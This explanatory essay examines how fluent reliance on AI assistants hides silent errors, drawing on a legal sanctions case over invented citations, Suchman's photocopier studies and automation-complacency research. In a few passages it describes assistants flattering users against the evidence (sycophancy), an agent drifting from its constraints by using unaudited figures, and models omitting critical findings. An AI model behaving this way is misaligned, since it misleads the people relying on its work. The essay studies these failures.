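# How fluent reliance on AI assistants hides their errors from the people using them

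## What it means for an error to be hidden from the user

Fluent reliance is the smooth, habitual use of an AI assistant by someone who is focused on the task rather than on the assistant. An assistant is a program, now almost always running on a large language model, that answers questions, drafts documents, writes code or carries out longer jobs for a person. The habit is usually harmless, and it accounts for much of the assistant's value, since a user who inspected every sentence would save little time. But a language model can produce a false statement in the same competent prose as a true one, and a user focused on the task has little reason to check it. Philosophers, psychologists of automation and interface designers have studied parts of this problem using different terms, so the basic ones need careful definition. One lawsuit over an insurance claim illustrates most of them.

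### Nine wrong citations out of 27

In April 2025, lawyers for Jacquelyn Lacey, who was suing State Farm General Insurance in federal court in the Central District of California, sent a ten-page brief to Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge. He was the court's special master, an outside official appointed to settle a dispute over which documents the insurer could withhold. In his later sanctions order (C.D. Cal. 2025), Wilner found that about nine of the brief's 27 legal citations were wrong in some way and that at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

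Wilner did not notice the errors when he read the brief. He wrote that its authorities had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, so he went to the legal database Westlaw to learn more about them. A long passage that the brief quoted from a 1985 California decision, *National Steel Products*, was not in the decision. He could not find another case, *Booth v. Allstate*, by citation or by name. Both items strongly favoured Lacey's side. Two hours after Wilner emailed the lawyers, they filed a revised brief without the two items, and an associate wrote that the references had been "inadvertently included". The revised brief still contained about half a dozen errors. The lawyers reported the second nonexistent case, *Davis v. City of Santa Ana*, only after Wilner had ordered one of the senior lawyers to check every citation personally.

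The lawyers explained how this happened in sworn declarations. Trent Copeland, a partner at one of Lacey's two law firms, was preparing for a trial and had little time, so he used three AI research tools (CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI feature and Google's Gemini) to prepare an outline. On 9 April he emailed it to colleagues at the other firm, who built it into the brief. He did not mention the tools. Ryan Keech, a partner there, declared that he had not doubted the citations because he had long worked with Copeland. Both men had assumed that someone would check the citations before filing. Copeland had also read the California State Bar's guidance on generative AI and knew he had a duty to double-check his sources, so ignorance of the risk explains very little. Wilner struck the briefs, refused Lacey the discovery she had requested, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100.

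The best-known case of this kind, *Mata v. Avianca*, is two years older. In this personal injury suit against an airline, two New York lawyers relied on at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and opposing counsel questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what they believed were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The suit is listed in Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about hallucinations, or content that a model makes up. The database had 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 on 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

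The number of new cases has nevertheless fallen. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the unfinished fourth. He told Robert that better models and tools are largely responsible, and that he does not consider the overall number very high. He is probably right about the models. But the database covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material (with a few exceptions where AI use was merely alleged), and Charlotin notes that there are necessarily more fake citations than it records. It omits those that nobody looked up, as well as bad arguments that rest on real cases. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, points out that most of the recorded decisions involve people representing themselves, and that AI's legal mistakes range from fake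 cases to arguments that hurt the client without being noticed. A court can confirm with one search that a case does not exist, but confirming that an argument was the wrong one to make takes someone who knows the law and the client's position, and that person may never have a reason to check.

Science has the same problem on a larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references across 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. An invented reference is among the easiest false statements to check, because a reader only has to find out whether the work exists. If so many get past authors, co-authors, moderators and editors, there is little reason to expect people to catch more of the errors in claims that take an hour's reading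 to verify.

### The hammer and the disturbed mouse

People usually notice when a hand tool is faulty, and the philosopher Martin Heidegger gave the classic account of why in *Being and Time* (1927). *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand* (Dotov, Nie and Chemero, 2010) summarises the reading of Heidegger that cognitive scientists have taken up, which distinguishes three ways of encountering a thing. A carpenter who is driving nails without difficulty encounters the hammer as *ready-to-hand*. Her attention is on what she is building, and she has no explicit awareness of the hammer's size or colour. If the hammer is too heavy, the nails are too soft, or the board has a knot in an awkward place, the hammer becomes *unready-to-hand*. She is still trying to use it, but now she has to attend to it. If she puts the work aside and considers the hammer as an object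 with a certain weight, shape and colour, she encounters it as *present-at-hand*.

A *breakdown* is the moment when a tool stops working as expected and the user starts to notice the tool itself. The word came into computing largely through *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986) by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, who drew on Heidegger to argue against the view that thought is symbol manipulation. They concluded that designers should understand how tools go unnoticed in use and should work on "anticipating the breakdowns that will occur in their use". They extended the idea to language, arguing that people in a conversation notice its structure only when something fails. On this account, speakers need infrequent breakdowns and a standing commitment to talk things through when one happens, rather than an objective criterion of meaning.

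Claire O'Malley, in *Book Reviews*, found the ideas stimulating but the book disappointing. She wrote that it offered ways of thinking about design but no theory of it. Her sharpest complaint concerned Winograd and Flores's own example, the Coordinator, a program whose interface they had modelled on a theory of conversation. She thought it would force users to pay attention to speech acts, such as requests and promises, that normally stay in the background, which is the fault Winograd and Flores found in other people's systems. They also expected that a machine with a limited imitation of human faculties would "intrude with apparently irregular and incomprehensible breakdowns", but no such breakdowns interrupted the people using Gemini and CoCounsel in the Lacey case. Winograd and Flores assumed that people would know when a conversation had failed, but people cannot resolve a failure by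 talking it through if neither side has noticed it.

For more than eighty years, Heidegger's account rested on readers agreeing that it matched their own experience. Dotov and colleagues tried to get laboratory evidence for it. Their participants played a one-minute computer game, similar to herding sheep, in which a dot fled from the pointer and the player used the mouse to keep it near the centre of a pen. While playing, they counted backwards by threes out loud. About halfway through, the program disturbed the link between mouse and pointer, so that the pointer jumped around the place where it should have been. A few seconds later, the mouse worked normally again. The researchers had tuned the disturbance in pilot trials to make the game difficult but not impossible.

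In the first experiment six students played six rounds each, with a motion-tracking marker on the hand and a disturbance of three seconds. The quantity of interest was the pattern in the small fluctuations of the hand's movement, which the researchers extracted with a technique called detrended fluctuation analysis. They took the sideways acceleration of the hand as a series of numbers and summed it into a running total. They cut this total into blocks of *n* samples, fitted a straight line to each block, subtracted the line, and computed the root mean square of what was left, *F*(*n*). Then they repeated the procedure for other block lengths. Longer blocks leave larger residues, and where the growth follows a power law,

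*F*(*n*) ∝ *n*^α,

the exponent α measures how strongly the fluctuations at one moment depend on those that came before. Random fluctuations with no memory, known as white noise, give α = 0.5. Higher values mean that correlations persist over long stretches, and α = 1 corresponds to ideal pink noise. The researchers followed a line of work that treats pink noise as the signature of a system whose parts continually shape one another, so that nobody can assign each part a separate fixed job. If hand and mouse together showed it, the mouse was functioning as a part of the player.

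Before the disturbance, α was significantly above 0.5. It fell while the mouse malfunctioned, then returned to a level that did not differ from the first. Even during the disturbance it stayed barely but significantly above 0.5, the white-noise value. Dotov and colleagues had hoped for a categorical difference and acknowledged that they found only a drop. They argued that a drop fits Heidegger's account well enough, because he treated the unready-to-hand as a deficient form of the ready-to-hand and because their mouse remained partly usable. That may be so, but the theory could have accommodated a total collapse just as easily, so the experiment was not a very severe test of it.

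The second experiment looked for the change in attention. The disturbance lasted six seconds this time, and the researchers measured how many numbers a player spoke in each six-second stretch of the game. They left out four players, two because they lost control of the dot and two because they never resumed counting after the disturbance. Among the remaining nine, counting slowed while the mouse malfunctioned and recovered once it worked again. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that players were now also paying attention to the mouse, which left less attention for the arithmetic.

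These experiments show, in two small groups of students, that a sudden fault in a familiar tool changes the pattern of a person's movements and takes capacity away from a second task. They do not show directly that attention went to the mouse. Dotov and colleagues said that they could track attention only indirectly and that other explanations were possible. An obvious one is that players concentrated on the fleeing dot because the game had become harder, and neither experiment included a period in which the game got harder while the mouse worked normally. The interpretation of the noise is also open to dispute. Meacham and Prado Casanova (2018) accept it in *The Over-Extended Mind*, but mention a continuing debate in cognitive science over whether pink noise indicates a single integrated system.

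The most important feature of the experiment for the question of hidden errors is that the fault was easy to see. The program redrew the screen every 35 milliseconds, so the person holding the mouse could see a bad movement of the pointer almost at once. The experiment did not test a mouse that steered the dot to a slightly wrong place while everything on the screen looked normal.

### Errors that let the work continue

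An invented citation does not interrupt the lawyer's work, because it fits the sentence and supports the argument. Wilner, who had used none of the tools, found the error by searching Westlaw five days after Copeland's email. Wilner recognised that Lacey was not at fault but would still lose the discovery she had sought. When a hand tool such as a hammer breaks, the person using it usually notices and can fix the problem on the spot. An AI assistant's error can pass through several people over several days before anyone notices it, and by then others may have built on it.

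An error of this sort is a *silent error*, a mistake that produces no outward sign of failure and can be found only by looking for it. A *visible failure* is a mistake with an outward sign, such as an error message or a failed test. The second of the Lacey brief's three versions contained both in one sentence. Stray typing, "dfsadf", appeared in the middle of a quotation from *National Steel Products*. This was obviously an error, and Wilner called the change bizarre. The words on either side of it were clean legal English, but the court in *National Steel Products* had never written them. To find a silent error, the user has to treat the answer as what Heidegger calls present-at-hand, an object to examine, while the work is going well and there is no apparent reason to stop.

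How hidden an error is depends on who is reading and what tools they have. Readers could not see the *Booth v. Allstate* error on the page, but one search made it obvious. Sometimes two parties can work for a while from different understandings without either getting a sign of it. When the parties are a user and a machine, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman calls this a *garden path*.

"Fluent" can describe the use of a tool, when a practised person works through it without thinking about it, or wording that reads smoothly. Fluent reliance is a matter of use. The two often occur together with AI assistants, but the Lacey case shows that they are separate causes. Copeland was not a habitual user of CoCounsel, which he had only recently met in a training session at his firm. Keech did rely smoothly and out of long habit on Copeland, but not on an AI assistant. Wilner relied on no assistant, and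 was nearly persuaded by the wording and by how well the supposed authorities fitted the argument. So smooth wording can hide an error from someone who has no habit of trusting the machine, and a settled habit could presumably hide an error in a bare column of figures.

Invented cases are *factual or technical mistakes*, which also include wrong sums and faulty code. Two other kinds of error matter as much. *Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Suppose a shop owner tells an assistant that her falling sales must be seasonal and asks what it thinks. The assistant agrees, although the figures she has pasted in show the same fall in every month of the year. The reply may be polite and plausible, and because it confirms what she already believed, she has even less reason to check it. *Goal drift* is the gradual departure of an AI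 agent (an assistant that carries out many steps on its own) from the goal or constraints it was given. An agent told to shorten a financial report using only audited figures might, some hours later, fill gaps with numbers from press releases and still produce a report that looks like what the client ordered.

All three are forms of *misalignment* in the broad sense, which covers any departure of the assistant's behaviour from what the user asked for or meant. Writers on AI safety often reserve the word for the more serious case of a system whose aims conflict with those of its builders. The broad sense is more practical for someone trying to notice an error in a piece of work, because the output may look the same whatever the cause.

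People often confuse complacency with automation bias. *Complacency* means checking an automated system less than its actual error rate and the stakes warrant. *Automation bias* means following a system's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Complacency may cause no harm, and experimenters can observe it even while the machine performs perfectly, whereas automation bias requires an actual error or omission. Copeland displayed both when he passed on unverified research that turned out to be false. The terms fit his colleagues less well, because they did not know that a machine had been involved. They trusted the AI's output as they had learned to trust a partner at another firm, and they would not have seen a warning label on the AI's screen.

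Winograd and Flores asked designers to anticipate breakdowns, which for most tools means preventing or softening them. When an error is silent, nothing interrupts the user, so the designer may instead have to add an interruption. Meacham and Prado Casanova argued on ethical grounds that some disruption of the flow between a person and a digital tool can be a virtue of the design. Whether an interruption helps is a separate question, and answering it requires measuring how often people notice errors.

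The basic measure is the *catch rate*, the share of an assistant's wrong outputs that the person judging them recognises or corrects. The Lacey brief contained about nine faulty citations. The lawyers caught none before filing, and Wilner, an experienced judge with Westlaw open in front of him, caught two on his first reading, a catch rate of a little over 20 percent. Some of those he missed had only minor errors, such as a wrong page number. Even this rough figure can be calculated only because the lawyers afterwards had to check every citation. In everyday use no one does that, so the number of missed errors is unknown. A high catch rate can also result from rejecting outputs indiscriminately. A judge who rejected all 27 citations would have caught every faulty one, but would also have raised some 18 *false alarms*, correct outputs treated as wrong.

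## What the user and the machine can each see of the other

A misunderstanding is discovered only if some sign of it reaches a person or program that can recognise it. Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, filmed people using a photocopier for the first time and found that much of the evidence of their misunderstandings never reached the machine. Her colleagues at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto had built the copier's help system on a theory of human action that she thought was mistaken.

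### Situated action

According to that theory, people act on purpose by carrying out a plan, so a machine that holds the right plan can interpret what its user does. Suchman's alternative, *situated action*, is the view that people work out what to do from the circumstances they meet and use plans as a resource. She illustrated it with two navigators. A European navigator charts a course in advance and relates every move to it. A navigator from the Pacific islands of Truk starts with a destination and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the boat. He can point to his destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman argued that all purposeful action resembles the Trukese navigator's, even when people have a plan. Plans have to be vague because nobody can foresee the circumstances, and people leave out most of the improvising when they later describe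 what they did.

Instructions leave the same gap, because a reader told to slide a cover to the left must first work out which part of the machine is the cover. In conversation this rarely causes lasting trouble, because the person giving the instruction can see the other reach for the wrong thing and rephrase. In one experiment that Suchman cites, people teaching an assembly task face to face began with minimal descriptions and watched the apprentice to see whether they had said enough. Someone writing instructions can't watch the reader, and so has to anticipate every confusion.

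### The photocopier and the four columns

The copier was a large, feature-rich machine that customers had called "too complicated". Suchman recalls in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* that she persuaded her colleagues to install one at the centre and filmed co-workers, who were scientists and engineers, having trouble with it too. Her colleagues' remedy was an "expert help system", a program that asked about the originals and the copies the user wanted, chose a plan for the job, and displayed instructions one screen at a time. Each screen ended with an action that the copier could detect, such as closing a cover, and that action brought up the next screen. The program chose each screen by working backwards from the last step of the job, checking the conditions for each step until it found one that the user had not yet met.

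Many of the instructions higher up on a screen were for actions that the copier could not detect. Users naturally took a new screen as confirmation that they had done everything on the old one correctly. If they had misread an instruction for one of the undetectable actions, they would get no warning.

Suchman videotaped first-time users of this system, some of them in pairs, since two people working together have to explain to each other what they think is going on. She transcribed the tapes in four columns. The first held the users' words and actions that the machine could not detect, and the second held the few actions it could. The third held the machine's behaviour as the users saw it, and the fourth held the designers' reasons for making it respond that way. Nearly everything that explained the users' behaviour was in the first column, and she compared the machine's access to the users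 to looking through a keyhole.

### Closing the wrong cover

One pair wanted two-sided copies of a bound document. The copier could make these only from loose pages, so they first had to make an unbound master copy using a part called the Bound Document Aid. They opened it and laid the document on the glass. Next they had to slide the "document cover" to the left until it latched. This cover was inside the Aid, but one of them reached for the Aid itself, and the other looked at the diagram and agreed. They hesitated because the Aid did not move to the left, but then they shut it.

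When the screen changed, one of them concluded that they must have done it right. The other, who had not slid anything, was not so sure and said, "I just banged it down." They laughed and went on. Both had noticed that the action did not fit the instruction, but they gave more weight to the new screen than to their doubts.

The new screen was in fact the previous one, with the instructions for opening the Aid. According to the rationale in the fourth column, copying a bound document requires an open Aid, and the Aid was closed, so the program displayed the instructions for opening it. The users' doubts were all in the first column. They were also unlucky, because closing the Aid was the only wrong action that would have produced any response at that point. Getting no response might have helped them notice the mistake. In another of Suchman's transcripts, two users took papers from the wrong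 tray, waited 15 seconds while nothing happened, and then checked the instruction again and found the right one.

Users who did recognise the repeated screen took it as a sign that something had gone wrong, as they would a repeated remark in conversation. In one transcript of the same loop, users reopened the Aid, repeated the steps and spotted the real cover. In another, they decided that the machine was supposed to continue by itself. When it did not, they guessed that they needed to reposition the document, although the machine could not detect how the document lay on the glass.

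### False alarms and garden paths

Suchman called it a *false alarm* when a user's misconception makes a correct action look like a mistake. Two users who wanted five copies of a bound document finished the first page and found a single copy in the tray. It was the first page of the master copy, as an overview at the start had explained, so nothing was wrong. But they thought the machine had misunderstood them, and the next instruction on the screen made sense only if everything was in order. Later they waited 11 seconds for the other four copies to come out, then guessed they would have to repeat the procedure five times.

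On a *garden path*, the user makes a real mistake and the machine's response hides it. One woman wanted four copies of a three-page document. The instruction was to put all the pages into the document handler, but she loaded only the first, apparently without reading it. Suchman inferred that she was relying on experience with older copiers, which took one page at a time. The copier detected paper, offered the start button, and then delivered four copies of page one. "So it made four of the first?" the woman asked. She looked at the display for an answer, but it showed only that the copies had been made. She said "Okay," replaced the first page with the second, and waited. The copier did not continue because its program required her to clear the handler and finish the job first.

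Her question could have exposed the misunderstanding, because anyone who knew the copier would have understood from it what she had done wrong. But the machine could not hear her, and the message on its display was short enough to fit both what she thought had happened and what the program had registered. Suchman observed that by the time such users discover something is wrong, they may be unable to work out where it began.

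The tapes do not show how often this happens, because Suchman chose tasks she had already seen cause trouble and analysed episodes closely instead of counting them. Her users were also beginners, whereas fluent reliance comes with practice. Still, the woman with the three pages went wrong by following a habit that had worked on other machines.

### The objection from symbols

The best-known attack on situated action is *Situated Action* (1993), by the psychologist Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Vera and Simon took supporters of situated action to be claiming that planning and internal representation are irrelevant to everyday behaviour, and that no theory of symbol processing could explain it. They replied that a symbol system is one that stores patterns standing for things, forms those patterns from what it senses, and uses them to produce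 actions. Such a system can plan, but it can also respond directly to what it senses, or alternate between sensing, thinking and acting with no long-term plan. On this definition, the Trukese navigator is not a counterexample. Vera and Simon also thought that studying how people use an interface and studying how they think are complementary.

Suchman's *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993) appeared in the same issue of *Cognitive Science*. She drew on that exchange again in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, where she reprinted her original text almost unchanged because she believed the argument still held. In her new summary, plans and instructions presuppose improvised action that they cannot fully specify. This is a more modest claim than the one Vera and Simon attacked, and she had never called plans irrelevant. The 1987 book version, in a passage quoted in Svein's *Planmessighet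 og hverdagsliv* (2023), compares a plan to a map, which travellers use but which does not control their movements. Clancey's paper, also titled *Situated Action* (1993), went further and denied that brain processes are the same kind of thing as the symbols people write.

Vera and Simon are more convincing about symbols in general, at least against anyone who holds the extreme view. But the copier study does not depend on that argument, because the woman's question failed to reach the program whether or not her mind works by manipulating symbols. The practical dispute is over how much of the problem designers can solve with a better model of the situation. Suchman conceded that they could easily test for a second page, but she expected other versions of the problem to be harder to test for.

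### A coding agent in four columns

The same columns apply to an AI agent that writes software. In an invented example, a developer wants a program to round each invoice's total to the cent, but the agent interprets the request as rounding every line.

| Developer, hidden from the agent | Developer, available to the agent | Agent, visible to the developer | Reason for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
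| Remembers a customer's complaint about a total of $10.002 | Asks for invoice amounts rounded to the cent | Proposes to round invoice amounts to the cent | In the code, "amount" is the name of the figure on each line |
| Likes the proposal, which matches the request | Approves it | Edits the code and reports that all tests pass | Every test invoice has one line, so both readings give the same total |
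| Looks at a one-line invoice and considers the complaint settled | Accepts the change | Reports that the task is finished | No test has failed and no request is outstanding |

Three lines of $3.334 come to $10.00 if the program rounds the total, but to $9.99 if it rounds each line first. The misunderstanding could have surfaced in the first row if the agent had proposed to round "line amounts", because the developer could then have objected. But the complaint stayed in the first column and the meaning of "amount" stayed in the fourth. The phrase that passed between them was true on both readings, like the copier's message that the copies had been made. A test invoice with two or more lines might have exposed the error in the second row.

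A developer can usually read the changed code, so this error is less hidden than the copier user's. But the third column records what a person could see, and the person may look at much less than that. The copier's screen also displayed the instruction to load all the pages. Only logs of real coding sessions can show how often developers miss errors they could have seen.

### What has changed since 1985

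Suchman wrote that her analysis applied equally to the conversational interfaces of the 2000s, because a machine still registered only the user's actions that changed its state. That is less of a restriction now. A user can type the question about the four copies, and an assistant may also have the files, the earlier conversation and an image of the screen. Much of what was in the first column has moved to the second, and garden paths that depended on the machine not registering what the user said or did should be rarer.

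However, the assistant still lacks whatever the user doesn't mention, and people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them. Other garden paths have probably become more convincing. The copier displayed fixed text written for any user, and when the text was wrong, it often visibly didn't fit the user's situation. An assistant composes its reply for one person and can restate a request in that person's own words, which looks like evidence of understanding even when it has misinterpreted them. It also nearly always answers, so users rarely get the long silence that sent some of the copier's users back to the instructions. The fourth column has changed too. Suchman could find out why the copier had gone back a screen because its designers had written the rule. Nobody writes such a rule for each reply of a language model, and if the user asks the model for a reason, they have to judge that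 answer as well.

### When the assistant leaves something out

An *error of omission* is an assistant's failure to mention something the user needed to know, such as a warning. It leaves nothing in the third column to question, whereas the judge in the Lacey case could look up a citation because it was on the page.

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested for such omissions with 64 written descriptions of chest scans. Each contained a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as air trapped under pressure around a lung. When asked for all clinically significant findings, four models reported the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the dangerous finding in 8 percent of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 percent. In roughly 70 to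 75 percent of cases, the two OpenAI models completed the requested work-up but left out the dangerous finding, so a doctor reading one of those reports would have found a competent answer to the question asked.

More capable models did not reliably do better. On 24 of the scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the second finding in at most 9 percent of cases under narrow instructions. GPT-5 never reported it, although so many of its responses were empty that only nine comparisons remained for the work-up request. Claude Opus 4.8 usually mentioned the danger even when Shin forbade it. Short answers seem to be one reason for the omissions. When asked a single narrow question about the nodule, the models gave their shortest responses and almost never reported the other finding. The Claude models mentioned it more often as further questions lengthened their answers.

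It is debatable whether these omissions are errors. Shin's strictest instruction was to report only the nodule and mention nothing else, and all four original models followed it, leaving out every dangerous finding. Shin answers that an instruction also causes the human version of the effect, in which people told to count basketball passes overlook someone in a gorilla suit. That supports the comparison with people, but it does not show that the models were wrong to follow the instruction. The request for a work-up is better evidence of error, because it did not forbid anything, and a doctor who makes it would surely want to hear about a collapsing lung. The scenarios came from templates, and two language models did the scoring, with spot-checks by Shin, so the percentages may not apply to real scans or newer models.

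Shin also tried a remedy. He gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the scan descriptions together with GPT-4o mini's narrow reports, which had missed the dangerous finding in all 24 scenarios, and asked it to flag anything critical the reports had left out. It flagged all 24 missed findings. On 24 matched descriptions with no second danger, it raised three unnecessary alerts. The second model could find the omissions because it had the original description to compare with the report, which someone who reads only the report lacks.

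## Why people check a reliable system less

Suchman's copier users often had no way to see what had gone wrong, but the lawyers in the Lacey case could have found the invented citations with a quick search and did not look. Psychologists have studied this kind of neglect since computers took over much of the work in cockpits and control rooms. They agree that it happens but still argue about whether it is a fault.

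### The job that automation leaves

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, described the problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers who regard people as slow and error-prone automate whatever a machine can do. The operator keeps the tasks nobody knew how to automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge thought this was strange because the company bought the machine for doing the work better than the operator, yet it asks the operator to judge whether the machine is working properly.

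People are also bad at monitoring. Norman Mackworth's experiments, which grew out of wartime radar work, had shown that even motivated people can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when little happens on it. Operators who no longer run the plant by hand also get out of practice, so they are least prepared when a difficult case arrives. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems might require the most training, because their operators rarely step in.

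*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, describes the same change from active controller to supervisor in air traffic control, nuclear power and patient monitoring. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (Qadir and Mumtaz, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI tutors. The problem is probably worse there, because students have to watch for mistakes in a subject they do not yet know.

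Someone reading an AI assistant's draft, like Mackworth's observers, is looking for errors or signals that seldom appear, and the reader is usually trying to get other work done too. Boredom may matter less for the reader, because a draft offers more to attend to than an empty radar screen.

### A steady machine and a changeable one

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation makes people less watchful. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten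 minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people with the steady routine were much worse at noticing its failures than people with the changeable one. When the researchers removed the steering and fuel tasks, leaving only the monitoring, people detected failures very efficiently, and equally well with either routine.

The study compared steady with changing automation, and the steady group included people whose automated routine was consistently poor. The result therefore supports the claim that people stop checking a machine that behaves the same way for a long time, which is narrower than the usual summary that they stop checking good machines. An AI assistant's reliability varies, often sharply, from topic to topic, but its prose reads much the same throughout. Tan et al. call a related problem silent reliability degradation, in which the automation gets worse without notice and the operator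 has to infer the change from a few partly random errors while carrying on with the task.

People neglected the gauges less when they had nothing else to do, which suggests that laziness or boredom was not the cause. In their 2010 review, "Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation", Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that when several tasks compete for a person's attention, the manual ones get it. Each uneventful stretch then seems to confirm that the automated task can be left alone, so the person attends to it even less, until a visible failure temporarily interrupts the pattern. Parasuraman and Manzey treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of this process. They found both in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not remove complacency.

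Their account also covers people who look at the right gauge but fail to take in what it shows, like the viewers who missed a person in a gorilla suit while counting basketball passes. A log entry showing that a user opened a file is therefore weak evidence that she checked it.

### Missing what the aid missed

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes it in full. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events over eight trials of about eight minutes each. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do.

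The aid did not flag six of the events, and missing one of these was an *omission error*. It gave a wrong instruction at six others, and following it was a *commission error*. The researchers had told the aided students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid, gauges and map were all on one screen.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 percent). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

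Even so, the aid did more good than harm. Across all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly 88.67 times on average, compared with 83.68 for students without it. Later accounts tend to omit this. Qadir and Mumtaz write that people with such aids performed worse than people without them, which is true only of the events the aid missed. They also attribute error rates of 55 percent and nearly 100 percent to the work of Skitka and her colleagues. But Parasuraman and Manzey give those as results from airline pilots whom Mosier's team tested separately, so professional training evidently did not protect the pilots from such errors.

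On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability, so excessive confidence in it doesn't explain their errors. The aid announced 94 percent of events and gave correct instructions 94 percent of the time, while their average estimates were 81 and 82 percent. If they thought nearly one instruction in five was wrong, they had good reason to glance at the accurate gauge a few centimetres away. Skitka found that students made more errors of both kinds if they felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the events, or that following it made them more accurate. It is unclear whether students who rated the aid as more reliable made more errors, because the report's correlation table implies that they did, but the opposite conclusion appears in its text.

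A second experiment tested remedies. Skitka had 48 students work alone and 96 work in pairs, with a co-pilot who shared the monitoring but also had multiplication problems to do. The second person made no difference to either kind of error. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction, as the display did for half of the participants, also made no difference. Telling students in training that they must verify instructions did not significantly help either. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but left omission errors unchanged, perhaps because an instruction on the screen can remind a trained person to check it, while an event that the aid has missed produces no such reminder.

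### Whether it is a mistake to stop checking

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that these experiments had not demonstrated complacency. A person monitoring several things should look most often at whatever changes or fails most often. Even if she does this perfectly, she will seldom look at a very reliable source and will miss some of its failures, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. To prove it, an experimenter would have to work out how often an ideal monitor would look and show that the real one looked less often, but the experiments had mostly counted how many failures people detected.

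In 2004, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel criticized the concept of complacency more harshly, calling it a folk model, an everyday label that passes for an explanation. If an accident investigator concludes that a pilot missed a warning because he was complacent, and the only evidence of complacency is that he missed the warning, the conclusion explains nothing and no observation could disprove it.

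Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, defending concepts such as trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure these states separately from the performance they are meant to explain, and that theories about them make predictions that can fail. The prediction tested in the 1993 experiment would have failed if people had watched the steady and changeable routines equally well.

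Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism is fair for many accident reports, but much less so for a controlled experiment. Moray and Inagaki's is harder to answer, though Skitka's data suggest a partial reply. If the aided students were sensibly saving their attention for the tracking task, they should have done better at it. Their tracking was not significantly better than the unaided students', and they reported just as much effort. The unaided students, with the same joystick and gauges, caught nearly every event. So checking the gauges seems to have taken little effort, and the students who skipped it gained nothing that Skitka could measure. But the students weren't told how much a missed event would count against them, and without knowing that, nobody can calculate how often they should have looked.

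### When a check is worth its cost

With prices attached, the calculation is short. Let *p* be the share of an assistant's outputs that are wrong, *s* the chance that a check finds an error when there is one, *L* the loss if the error gets through, and *c* the cost of checking. If errors are easy to fix once someone has found them, checking pays when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*.

A hypothetical analyst uses an AI assistant to draft short memos. Checking a memo takes her 10 minutes and catches half of the errors, and each error that gets through takes 600 minutes to fix. The break-even error rate is therefore 10 / (0.5 × 600), or 3.3 percent. The table shows the results for 1,000 memos as the assistant improves, if the analyst always chooses whichever option takes the least time on average.

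| Error rate | Cheaper policy | Errors that escape | Minutes spent checking | Minutes lost to errors | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Check every memo | 20 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 22,000 |
| 3% | Check none | 30 | 0 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| 2% | Check none | 20 | 0 | 12,000 | 12,000 |

When the assistant's error rate falls from 4 to 3 percent, it makes fewer errors, but the number that go uncaught rises from 20 to 30 because the analyst stops checking and her catch rate falls from 50 percent to zero. She is right to stop. If she had kept checking at 3 percent, only 15 errors would have gone uncaught, but the total would have been higher, at 19,000 minutes. The number of uncaught errors doesn't return to 20 until the error rate falls to 2 percent.

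This supports Moray and Inagaki, provided that the person deciding whether to check bears the whole loss and knows the error rate. Often neither is true. In the Lacey case, the client bore part of the loss from her lawyers' unchecked citations. If the analyst bears only 200 of the 600 minutes, her break-even rate rises to 10 percent. At any error rate between 3.3 and 10 percent, she then saves time by not checking, but other people lose more than she saves. Holding her accountable for the full loss would return her break-even rate to 3.3 percent.

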